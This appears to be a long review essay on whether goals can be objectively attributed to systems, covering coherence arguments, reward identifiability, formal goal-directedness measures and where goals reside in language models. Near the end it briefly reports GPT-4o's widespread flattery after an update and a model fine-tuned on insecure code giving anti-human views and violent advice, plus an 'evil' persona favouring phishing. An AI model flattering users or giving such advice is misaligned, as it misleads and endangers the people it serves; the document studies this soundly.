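An agent can also avoid dominated strategies without maximising expected utility. Suppose it prefers painting A to A⁻, a slightly damaged version, but has no settled preference between either of them and a sculpture. No single utility function represents these preferences, because the sculpture would need the same utility as both A and A⁻, which have different utilities. The agent can still avoid ending up with A⁻ when it could have kept A, by never accepting anything worse than something it has already given up.

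The link also fails in the other direction, because an agent can maximise expected utility and still make a dominated choice. Leonard Savage's theory derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences. *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) shows that the theory can rank an act as equal to another that is better in every state of an event the agent takes seriously. For example, the theory allows a lottery with a ticket for every whole number, in which each ticket has a probability of zero but some ticket is certain to win. If one act yields 1/n more utility than another when ticket n wins, it is better whichever ticket wins. But the tickets up to any number N have a total probability of zero, and beyond N the gain is less than 1/N. The expected gain is therefore smaller than every positive number, which makes it zero. A forum post on the same result, *Savage's Axioms Make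 Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (2026), applies it to the coherence debate. The example needs infinitely many possibilities, so it probably matters little for any actual machine.

### Goals about the state of the world

The two-line proof uses a goal that mentions the system's own actions at every step. If we allow only goals about the state of the world, such as the temperature of a room, behaviour in a known environment can tell us something definite about the goal. Suppose a room can be at 19, 20 or 21 degrees, and that turning the boiler on raises the temperature by one degree and turning it off lowers it by one, within that range. A thermostat turns the boiler on at 19 and off at 21. If each of these is the only best action at that temperature, then 20 must have a higher score than both 19 and 21. Otherwise 19 or 21 would have the top score, or share it, and the thermostat could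 do at least as well by staying there, with the boiler off at 19 or on at 21.

The restriction no longer helps if the interpreter may also choose how the environment works. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) proves that, for any goal of this kind that doesn't score all states equally, each policy is the only best one in an equal share of possible environments. If the two-state thermostat wants warmth, it should choose the action more likely to make the room warm next. "On when cold, off when warm" is therefore the best policy if "on" is more likely to warm a cold room and "off" is more likely to keep a warm room warm. This is true in a quarter of environments, if we count all combinations of probabilities equally. Each of the other three policies is also best in a quarter of them, and the same holds if the thermostat wants cold. An interpreter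 who attributes beliefs about the environment along with a goal can therefore match any policy to either goal, much as one could treat Karl with his umbrella as a pessimist or an optimist.

The states that a goal concerns must also exclude records of the past. If a state includes a complete log of what the system has done, it is equivalent to a history, and the original proof works again. Shah objected that restricting goals to states leaves out things we care about, and that we have no reason to assume an AI system's goals concern only snapshots of the world. Someone who wants to keep a promise, for instance, cares how things came about as well as how they end.

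Even this restriction doesn't exclude the rock. If the rock can do only one thing, then doing it maximises every goal about states. We should also require that the system had some option that would have served the goal less well.

### A list of goals fixed in advance

Suppose that before watching a thermostat we list ten possible goals for it, each to hold the room at a different one of ten temperatures. With ten temperatures and two actions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies. If a fixed rule settles ties, each goal has one best policy, so at most ten policies, less than 1 per cent of the total, can pass. We therefore learn a good deal if the thermostat passes.

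The list of possible goals has to be fixed before the interpreter sees the policy, because otherwise the interpreter can always add the goal of doing exactly what the policy does. Researchers rarely write out a list, but they get a similar effect by limiting the form of the reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* considers rewards that are sparse (most of their entries are zero) or have a low rank (a few basic patterns combine to produce them). Such limits are reasonable when we know roughly what kind of thing a system might want. With an unfamiliar machine, we may exclude its real goal and wrongly conclude that it has none. The limits also depend on an assumption about the planner, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that any goal on the list can fit any behaviour if the planner is unrestricted.

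### The same goal in many environments

A delivery robot in a building with only one corridor sets off the same way for every room at the far end, so we can't tell from its direction which room it is heading for, as we could in a building with more corridors. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous even with unlimited feedback from it, and that some environments reveal much more than others.

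More exact results describe what remains unknown. Suppose we know that an agent is noisily rational, how much it discounts the future, and how its environment works. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that behaviour then reveals the reward only up to what researchers call potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward r with

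r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where β is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over the states that might come next. When we add up the discounted rewards over a long run, each Φ(s′) cancels with the −Φ(s) of the following step. Only −Φ of the starting state is left, and no later action can change that. The two rewards therefore lead to the same behaviour, however much of it we observe. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem from small tables of states and actions to much more general spaces.

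Observing behaviour in different environments can remove this ambiguity. The average E[Φ(s′)] depends on how the environment responds to an action, so a change to the reward that cancels out in one building usually won't in another. In 2021, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that observing a noisily rational agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, resolves the ambiguity. Identifying the reward completely may not be necessary. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that a reward recovered from sufficiently varied environments will also work in new ones.

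Changing the environment can also show whether a system has a goal beyond its habits. Suppose an electrician connects the thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of the boiler. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, and the room gets colder. The rule "on when cold, off when warm" fits this behaviour in both environments, but the goal of holding the room at 20 degrees fits only in the old one. Dennett's richer thermostat would detect the change and reverse its switching, so only the goal fits its behaviour in both. The test is fair only if the system has had a chance to discover the change. Otherwise it may want a warm room and still believe that it controls a boiler.

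All these results about recovering rewards assume that we know how the agent plans, so they don't affect Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion. A system that always takes the worst action under a reversed reward behaves exactly like one that always takes the best action under the original reward, in any environment we could build.

### Assumptions about the agent

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that observation must be combined with "normative assumptions" about what counts as approximately rational and which rewards are likely. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

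Some of the assumptions are easy to accept. A desire is a state that tends to bring about its object, so to say that the thermostat hates everything it does is not to use "hate" in the ordinary sense. The indifferent planner would produce the same policy with any other reward, so the reward doesn't explain the policy. We can exclude both of these pairs by requiring that a desire help bring about its object, which takes no special knowledge of thermostats. The rational pair is harmless for a different reason, which is that its reward only repeats the policy.

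Goals are much harder to attribute to agents that are only partly rational. If a chess program loses its queen, it may be a weak player that wants to win or a strong one that wants to lose its queen. A man who keeps resolving to save money and then spends it may lack self-control, or he may want the things he buys and enjoy making resolutions. In both examples, the want influences behaviour in the normal way under either interpretation.

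Researchers usually make a specific assumption about how the agent plans and accept that it is not quite right. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no realistic model of human planning will be free of error. For example, most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, although much psychological research suggests they don't. Skalse and Abate therefore worked out how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes wrong. They also point out that the error matters less if we only want to imitate someone. A false account of a driver's goals can still be useful for programming a car to drive well, but not for finding out what the driver wants.

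An agent's behaviour may reveal little about its goal, even when the agent is getting better at pursuing it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers learners whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero. In general, their behaviour reveals only which action they prefer in each state, not how much they prefer it or how they rank the others. If we also assume that they choose better actions more often, according to a specific formula, we can estimate the whole reward function, with a guarantee that depends on how often they visit each state. The paper notes that human learners don't satisfy this assumption exactly.

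Another approach is to learn the planner from cases where we already know the reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model on behaviour in tasks with known rewards, then uses it to infer unknown ones. It cites earlier work that used the fact that drivers don't want to hit obstacles to estimate how skilled a driver was. This approach replaces a guess about the planner with evidence, but we still have to know what the agent wanted in the training tasks and assume that it plans the same way in the new ones.

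We could also look inside the agent to identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand will almost certainly win, but Bob is betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. In this situation the two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a program, we could read whether it estimates the chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when that chance is high or low. But this works only if the variable labelled as the probability of winning really represents that probability, and we can't establish that from its name.

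## Formal measures that can answer that a system has no goal

Every behaviour fits some goal, so a measure can conclude that a rock has no goal only by comparing that goal with something else. Researchers have compared it with a mechanical description of the same behaviour, with chance, and with what the system does when its actions have different effects. Others have asked whether a machine's internal states change as beliefs should. None of these approaches has settled the matter. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, still treats precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as work to be done.

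### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned two of Dennett's stances into rival explanations of a single record of behaviour. A device, in their sense, is a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs. An agent is a goal together with a tendency to choose the actions that best serve it. The observer supplies the record, a list of devices, a list of goals, a weight for each item on both lists, and a model of the environment. Every device and every goal gives the recorded actions some probability. Let D be the weighted average of these probabilities for the devices and G the weighted average for the agents. For an observer who starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives

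P(agent | record) = G / (G + D).

The agents do not have to be perfect. Each takes a best action with probability 1 − ε, and the calculation averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chose its direction by a rule based on its last move and what was directly in front of it, and there are about 10¹⁴ such rules. An agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons.

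| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | Over 30 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have done | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

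The slow route to the blue balloon is better evidence of an agent than the direct route to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and the record of the movement was longer. The method must classify every system as either an agent or a device. It classifies the randomly moving triangle as a device because agent models predicted its movement slightly worse than device models did, although no device model predicted it well.

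The result can depend heavily on the list of agents. In another record, the triangle set off towards the magenta balloon, then turned round and went to the green one. If agents must keep a single goal throughout, the odds favour the device explanation by about a trillion to one. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the odds favoured the agent explanation by an even larger margin.

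They also discuss some of Dennett's examples informally. A falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws explain why it falls in a parabola and a desire to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves without searching ahead is purely reactive, but "it wants to win" is a much shorter description of it than a mechanical one, which would be a huge list of numbers.

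A stone at rest is a harder case. Suppose it could stay or roll away at each step, always stays, and always faces the same surroundings. Under the formulas that Orseau and colleagues used for the triangle, T such steps have a probability of 1/(T + 1) if the stone is a device. They have the same probability if it is an agent and staying put is the only goal on the list, so the probability that the stone is an agent remains one half however long we watch. The result is the same if rolling away is the only goal on the list, because ε can be close to 1, which describes an agent that nearly always does the opposite of what it wants.

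Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make this complaint more generally in *Discovering Agents*. When a system has only a few possible behaviours, each already has a very short description, and no goal can shorten it much. They add that the comparison uses only what the system actually does. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as any agent could.

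The weights can also make the measure trivial again. Suppose the list of devices contains every computer program, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Some of these programs contain a planner and a goal, so every agent also appears among the devices, with a fixed number of extra bits for the planner. No record can then raise the odds in favour of an agent above a fixed limit. Orseau and colleagues consider a different weighting that also penalises programs for running slowly. But their calculation does not penalise agents for planning, so devices are penalised too heavily by comparison and "everything may look like an agent". They suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals, for example by counting each bit of a goal twice, but the record cannot show whether twice is the right amount.

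### Treating a machine's states as beliefs

Instead of comparing predictions, Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether a machine's inner workings are consistent with having beliefs and a goal. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which someone must choose actions to earn rewards without seeing the full state of the world. The interpreter needs a complete description of the machine, including how each input changes its state and which output each state produces. The interpreter then proposes a POMDP and assigns a belief about its hidden state to every state of the machine. Two conditions must hold:

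- When an input moves the machine to a new state, the new belief must be the one that Bayes' rule gives, starting from the old belief.
- In every state, the machine's output must be the best action given its belief.

If both hold, Biehl and Virgo call the machine and the POMDP together an agent.

They give an example based on a problem that Sondik published in 1978. The machine's state is a number m between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that a hidden condition is of type 1 rather than type 2. Suppose m is 0.5. The machine outputs action 2, as it does whenever m is at least 0.1188. In Sondik's problem, this action leaves a type 1 condition unchanged half the time and turns type 2 into type 1 in 40 per cent of cases, so the probability of type 1 should now be 0.45. The machine then receives a signal that occurs 90 per cent of the time with type 1 and 40 per cent of the time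 with type 2. Bayes' rule gives

(0.9 × 0.45) / (0.9 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.55) = 0.648.

The machine's rule for this case sets its new state to 9/5 − 72/(5m + 60), which is also 0.648. A machine that moved to 0.7 instead would fail under this interpretation.

The test is demanding if the POMDP is fixed, but the interpreter may choose it. For any machine whose next state depends only on its current state and input, the interpreter can construct a POMDP that makes the machine pass. The hidden condition is an exact copy of the machine's own state, and the interpreter treats the machine as certain of it. The reward is 1 for the output the machine produces in that state and 0 for any other. Each input changes the machine's state and the hidden condition in the same way, so the machine's certainty is always justified and every output is the best one. A rock passes even more easily because it has only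 one state and one output.

A thermostat passes under several interpretations. In a deviant one, it takes a cold reading as a sign that the room is hot and tries to cool the room with what it believes is an air conditioner. Biehl and Virgo require beliefs to be consistent but not correct, and they say that the hidden states and the goal "only need to exist in the mathematical sense". They also require exact Bayesian updating, so a program that makes sensible but rough estimates of its surroundings fails under the sensible interpretation, though it may still pass under a contrived one.

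McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider only how a system would respond to any series of inputs, not its internal states. They describe the mind attributed to the system using an imaginary environment with a signal for success. The system passes if no other behaviour would give a higher probability of succeeding at least once. They prove that every system passes for some environment, and that a system is the only best one for some environment exactly when its behaviour has no randomness. The second result uses a variant of the two-line proof, in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour makes success impossible. Their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), concludes that this casts doubt on Orseau and colleagues' proposed way of telling agents from non-agents by behaviour.

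The framework also reveals a less obvious ambiguity about what a system wants and believes. Suppose a system acts twice. After its first action, there is a 90 per cent chance that it has succeeded and is in environment X. Otherwise it has failed and is in environment Y. It cannot tell which environment it is in. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. A system that wants to succeed at least once should choose B, because in X it has nothing left to gain. But an observer who sees it choose B could also conclude that it is convinced it is in Y. Both accounts fit everything it will do from then on.

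McGregor and colleagues see this variety of interpretations as a strength because they consider the intentional stance optional. They admit that their framework leaves out Dennett's idea that the stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. The framework identifies which attributions are consistent but doesn't rank them. They suspect that the solution is bounded rationality, which would mean comparing a system only with others that have similar limits on memory or computation. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) takes a similar approach, in which the observer decides which conditions count as good for the system, so different observers may attribute different norms and beliefs to it.

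### Changing what the actions do

Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions affected the world differently. A rock in a pipe is not an agent, because it would not grow if somebody fitted a wider pipe. A company that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, so it counts as an agent.

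They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it goes where it intended only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left, or change the ice so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. Left becomes the better choice in either case. If the mouse switches to left once it has had time to learn about the change, it is adapting to the effects of its actions.

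Further experiments show what the mouse's goal is. The experimenters can make its chance of getting cheese the same wherever it ends up. If it then stops adapting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. The experimenters can also remove all the effects of its choice. If its behaviour still changes with the location of the cheese, it isn't changing for the sake of those effects, so the test does not count the choice as a decision. The final output is a diagram of the decisions and the outcomes they serve.

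The researcher has to supply the variables, a distinction between each variable and the mechanism that controls it, and ways of changing the mechanisms so that the system can find out about the changes. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds exactly the right decisions and goals, but only if any agents present always choose optimally and nothing except a decision adapts in the way the procedure looks for. The second assumption rules out false positives in advance. For example, a moth population's wings may darken over many generations as the local trees darken, because birds eat the moths they can see. The colour would stop adapting if it no longer affected survival, so the population seems to pass the procedure's test. The theorem gives us no reason to accept that the population has survival as a goal, though some people will accept it.

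An ordinary thermostat fails the test, because it goes on switching as before if somebody replaces the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it together as an agent. They treat most trained AI systems the same way, because the finished policy no longer changes but training would have produced a different one in a different environment. They consider this an insight into how simple agents get their goals. Including the creation process also makes the test easier to pass. A lectern passes if we include the carpenter, who would have built it taller for taller speakers, and even the rock in the pipe passes if we include a plumber who picked it for its size. In these cases it seems better to attribute the goal to the maker.

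Where we draw the boundary can also change which goal we find. In a common design for learning systems, an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. If we apply the procedure to each part separately, we find two agents. The actor aims to do what the critic rates highly, and the critic aims to predict accurately, so neither has reward as its goal. If we treat the two parts as one system, we find a single agent that tries to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions, but someone worried about what the system will do to get its reward needs the single-agent description.

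Other researchers have adopted the idea without the full procedure. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of "functional agency" on the idea, partly because the definition concerns a system's behavior and does not require consciousness.

### Scoring a goal against chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) objects that nothing determines which variables are mechanisms. We can describe the same mouse with or without separate variables for mechanisms, and Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent only if we include them. The paper therefore uses an ordinary causal model and replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score for how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than chance does.

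The researcher chooses which variables count as the system's decisions and specifies a goal or a class of goals. For each level of success at the goal, the method takes the most random policy that achieves that level, which minimizes assumptions about the system beyond its goal and competence. It then uses whichever of these policies best predicts the system's actual choices.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse goes towards it 90 per cent of the time. If we give cheese a utility of 1 and no cheese −1, the predicted probability of going towards the cheese is

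e^β / (e^β + e^−β),

where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues cheese. The best prediction has β ≈ 1.10, which makes this probability 0.9. Taking logarithms to base 2, the average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then

0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ −0.469.

Chance gives each choice a probability of one half, so its average is −1. The score is the difference, 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits per choice. A mouse that goes the right way 80 per cent of the time scores 0.278, one that is always right scores 1, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

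A mouse that goes towards the cheese only 10 per cent of the time also scores 0.531, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues say this fits their purpose of measuring how unlikely it is that the performance is an accident. Anyone who wants to distinguish seeking cheese from avoiding it can make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

A rock with only one option scores 0, since chance already predicts it perfectly. A system also scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect. A thermostat that always makes the choice that brings the room closer to 20 degrees scores 1 bit per choice, the most possible with two options. A perfect mouse gets the same score, because the measure doesn't depend on how simple the mechanism is. Scores can be higher when there are more options, so a chess program choosing among 32 legal moves could score up to 5 bits on a move.

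### When the goal may be anything

The score depends heavily on which goals we allow. In the table below, the cheese is again equally likely to be on either side. The list-follower turns according to a fixed list, half left and half right, that is unrelated to where the cheese is. In the last column, a goal may be any function of the mouse's action, the cheese's position and the trial number.

| Mouse | Goals about cheese | Goals about where the mouse ends up | Any function |
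|---|---|---|---|
| Goes towards the cheese 90% of the time | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Follows the fixed list | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When any function is allowed, the list-follower gets the highest possible score and beats the mouse that usually finds the cheese. The score then measures only how predictable a system's choices are from its situation. The coin-tossing mouse still scores 0, but only if the researcher knows its true probabilities. If the researcher has only a record of ten tosses and chooses the goal afterwards, the goal of making exactly those ten turns scores the full 10 bits.

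MacDermott and colleagues avoid this result by letting researchers exclude the system's own actions from its possible goals. They mention a penalty on complicated goals as an alternative. Excluding actions helps with the list-follower, but not with the mouse that always goes left, since its final position reveals what it did. For the same reason, a rock that stays put gets the highest score if we allow goals about its position and describe it as having had the choice to roll away.

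They tested the measure on a grid of forty squares with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. A small neural network searched for the goal, defined in terms of the agent's position, that best predicted the agent's behaviour. When the agent acted at random 10 per cent of the time, the best goal scored 26.1 over the whole task. At 90 per cent, it scored about 0.1. Searching for the best-fitting goal therefore did not make nearly random behaviour look purposeful.

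Another experiment shows why a high score doesn't identify the goal. The researchers rewarded an agent for reaching any square in a target region, and enlarged the region from one square to four. The score for the rewarded goal dropped from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it. But the agent always headed for the nearest part of the region, so the score for the best goal the network could find hardly changed (34.3 and 35.4). With the larger region, a narrower goal therefore scored higher than the one the researchers had rewarded.

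MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system's score for goals about earlier points in a chain of causes is at least as high as its score for goals about later ones. For example, if a system's choices affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it scores at least as high for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week. Researchers can therefore find evidence of a goal without waiting a week, but the distant goal never scores higher than the nearer one, even if the distant goal is the real one. The system's own action, taken together with its situation, comes at the start of the chain, so goals about actions can always score at least as high as any others.

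The score also covers only the situations the system encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move may therefore reach different parts of an environment and get very different scores. To calculate the score, researchers must also be able to run other policies in the environment, so observing the system is not enough.

A low score may mean that a system is not trying or that it cannot do better. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by comparing a system's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities. A weak system that does its best scores 1, and one that performs no better than chance scores 0. To make this comparison, researchers have to measure the relevant abilities separately.

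### A stone that craves cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, either from behaviour or from a system's internals. Some of their examples concern goals that a system cannot influence. If there is no cheese in a grid, every strategy for pursuing cheese is equally good, including wandering about. The same is true for a stone that craves cheese but cannot move, and for a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes.

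These examples do little to undermine MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which gives 0 in all three cases. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this for the stone, but say that the result for the black hole depends on how we set up the model. They add that if 0 is the highest possible score, every behaviour is equally directed towards the cheese. That is true, but a score of 0 means there is no evidence of a goal in any of these behaviours, which is the right answer.

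Their objection about granularity is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any protein, or just to stop being hungry, and it may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. We can always make a goal more specific by adding a condition, but if the condition never made a difference in the recorded behaviour, we can't tell whether it belongs to the goal. If all the cheese in an experiment was cheddar, "cheese" and "cheddar" get the same score. The experimenters can test brie too, but they can't test every possible condition. The measures therefore leave the exact content of the goal open, though all the rival descriptions predict the mouse's behaviour much better than chance.

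Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that these models usually describe one agent in an environment that does not react to it strategically. If two mice compete for the cheese, each may have to guess what the other will do, including whether it is bluffing. The calculations then quickly become too large to carry out, which limits the use of the measures outside simple settings. But this is not a reason to think that there is nothing to measure.

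Rajcic and Søgaard argue against looking for goals inside a system, because different mechanisms can produce the same goal and a goal may depend partly on things outside the system. For example, a mouse may look for cheese while representing it only as something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained linear and non-linear probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither kind of probe did better than guessing. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly.

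The experiment supports a much weaker conclusion. Sorting points into two classes is hardly a goal in the sense that matters here, and the probes used only the raw weights. Each network did its task, so it must have contained enough information to do it, and the researchers could have identified the task by running the network on examples. A probe's failure therefore shows that this method could not extract the information. Copying internal states between runs, as with the delivery robot, would be more informative.

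*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about humans overriding AI agents, answers the worry that a goal is only an interpretation by saying that a formal measure "makes the interpretation explicit", since it states which candidate goals it uses. This answers part of the objection. Once two researchers agree on the variables and the candidate goals, the mouse's score of 0.531 does not depend on their opinions. But they may still disagree about which variables and goals to use, and Rajcic and Søgaard's main claim is that the result shows how well a system fits a particular model. Rajcic and Søgaard do not reject the measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions. They suggest watching how goal-directed behaviour develops in simulations with many agents, though somebody would still have to decide which behaviour counts as goal-directed.

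### What the researcher must supply

| Measure | Candidate goals | Boundary | Prior weights | Access and interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | A list | The system's inputs and outputs | For every goal and device | A record of behaviour and a model of the environment |
| Biehl and Virgo | A decision problem | The machine's inputs, states and outputs | None | A full description of the machine |
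| Kenton and colleagues | None, but the variables must include what the system cares about or a step towards it | The variables, with or without the creation process | None | Changes to mechanisms that the system can learn about |
| MacDermott and colleagues | A class of functions of chosen variables | Which variables are decisions | None | The ability to run other policies in the environment |

Only Orseau and colleagues need explicit prior weights, but restricting the class of allowed goals has a similar effect, because leaving a goal out is like giving it zero weight. The real goal may be missing from the class, so MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there is none. The adaptation test needs no list of goals, but it requires much more control over the system's surroundings, which is easy to arrange for a simulated mouse and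 very hard for a company.

Every measure needs a boundary around the system being measured. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) starts from a definition that requires an agent to have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adjust its actions to pursue that goal. It argues that whether a system has agency depends on a frame of reference, and suggests this would also hold under other definitions. The choice of boundary determines whether the adaptation test detects any goal for the thermostat, and which goal it detects for the actor and critic. Researchers can reduce the risk that this choice skews the result by settling the boundary before seeing the results and reporting what happens under other reasonable choices.

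MacDermott and colleagues suggest that applying their score to changed environments, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate real goals from accidental ones. Suppose we score a thermostat on the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees, but in half the trials we rewire the heating so that each of its actions has the opposite effect. An ordinary thermostat now makes the right choice only half the time and scores 0. One that detects the rewiring and reverses its switching still scores 1 bit per choice. A rock would still get the maximum score for the goal of staying in place, unless we also change the effect of keeping still, for example by putting the rock on a conveyor belt that carries it away whenever it doesn't move.

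## What the criteria say about language models and AI agents

Researchers can test whether a thermostat adapts to a new room because everyone agrees on what the thermostat is. It is much less clear what counts as the language model, since one trained network may hold thousands of conversations at once, on several machines, playing a tutor in one and a pirate in another. Anyone who attributes a goal to a language model therefore needs to specify whether they mean the network, one running copy of it, or the character it plays in a particular conversation.

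### What the goal would belong to

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare the candidates that philosophers have proposed and add personas to the list.

| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network that all the conversations share | It behaves very differently in different conversations |
| Physical instance | The hardware that runs the network | One conversation moves between machines, and one machine handles many conversations |
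| Virtual instance | The network as it runs in one conversation, on any hardware | A conversation can switch to another network |
| Thread | A series of virtual instances that hand on the record of the conversation | Each new network has only the text to go on |
| Persona | A stable character, such as the helpful assistant | There might be one for each conversation or one for the whole network |

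Chalmers identifies what the user is talking to as the conversation thread, because companies sometimes pass a conversation from one network to another partway through, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks this continuity is an illusion, because only the transcript connects one step of a conversation with the next.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that the transcript is only a small part of what connects the steps. A network produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each token it uses stored results from processing the earlier ones. Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, has 64,000 such connections by the 101st token (8 in each of 80 layers, to each of 100 earlier tokens). Some of them seem to carry plans. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with one ending in "grab it", a feature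 for "rabbit" became active before Claude had written the first word. If another network took over in the middle of the line, it would receive the words so far but not the plan, and it might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation with two networks probably contains two minds, one after the other.

The example also suggests that different goals could belong to different things. The plan to end with "rabbit" disappears when the network changes, so it belongs to the virtual instance. A user's request to book a flight is in the transcript, and any network that takes over can keep pursuing it. GPT-4o's flattery appeared in many separate conversations after one update, so it makes more sense to attribute it to the network or its usual persona.

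If an interpreter may draw the boundaries of an agent anywhere, almost any attribution can succeed. When a model is kind in one conversation and cruel in the next, the interpreter can say that there are two minds, each perfectly consistent. If the model changes halfway through a conversation, the interpreter can divide that too, and eventually assign every token to a separate agent that wanted to produce exactly that token. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who approach the question as interpretationists, therefore look for things whose behaviour we can predict from fairly simple and coherent beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. The second condition is essential because a goal that lasts for one token can't explain how a system gets around an obstacle.

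Personas are promising candidates for attribution because the same persona can recur across unrelated conversations. After researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, its answers in conversations unrelated to programming began to include anti-human views and violent advice. Other researchers found a direction in the activity of such networks that corresponds to this "evil" character. Adding activity along that direction brings out the character, and subtracting activity suppresses it. In a study of 275 roles, such as analyst and ghost, four directions out of about four thousand accounted for 70 per cent of the differences between roles in one network, but it took nineteen directions to do so in another.

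Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction that tracks how much a network likes a task. When the network is playing its usual assistant, the direction is strongly active for creative writing and only weakly active for a phishing email. When it is playing an evil character, the direction is strongly active for phishing. So the network uses the same mechanism for its preferences, but what it prefers depends on the character. Someone who measured the preferences of "the model" without checking which character was active could find either a strong or a weak preference for phishing.

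### Quasi-beliefs

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, calls the things we talk to "quasi-agents", with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret its behaviour, under an appropriate scheme, as that of a system that believes p. Interpretationists define belief itself this way. Chalmers defines only quasi-belief this way, so he doesn't have to decide whether language models really believe anything. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his warning that quasi-beliefs "are cheap". A robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them, since we can interpret it as believing that the flat has a certain shape and wanting to cover the floor.

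The prefix "quasi-" leaves open whether the states are genuine beliefs and desires, but it does not prevent trivial attribution. If we may interpret a lectern as wanting to stay where it is, then the lectern has a quasi-desire, and attributing a quasi-desire to it tells us no more than attributing a desire did. Whether the attribution is trivial depends on what counts as an "appropriate" interpretation scheme. If an appropriate scheme has to improve on the simpler descriptions available and still work in new situations, then the lectern has no quasi-desires, while the vacuum cleaner may have a few. A quasi-goal that meets this standard would be enough for an engineer who wants to predict what a system will do next.

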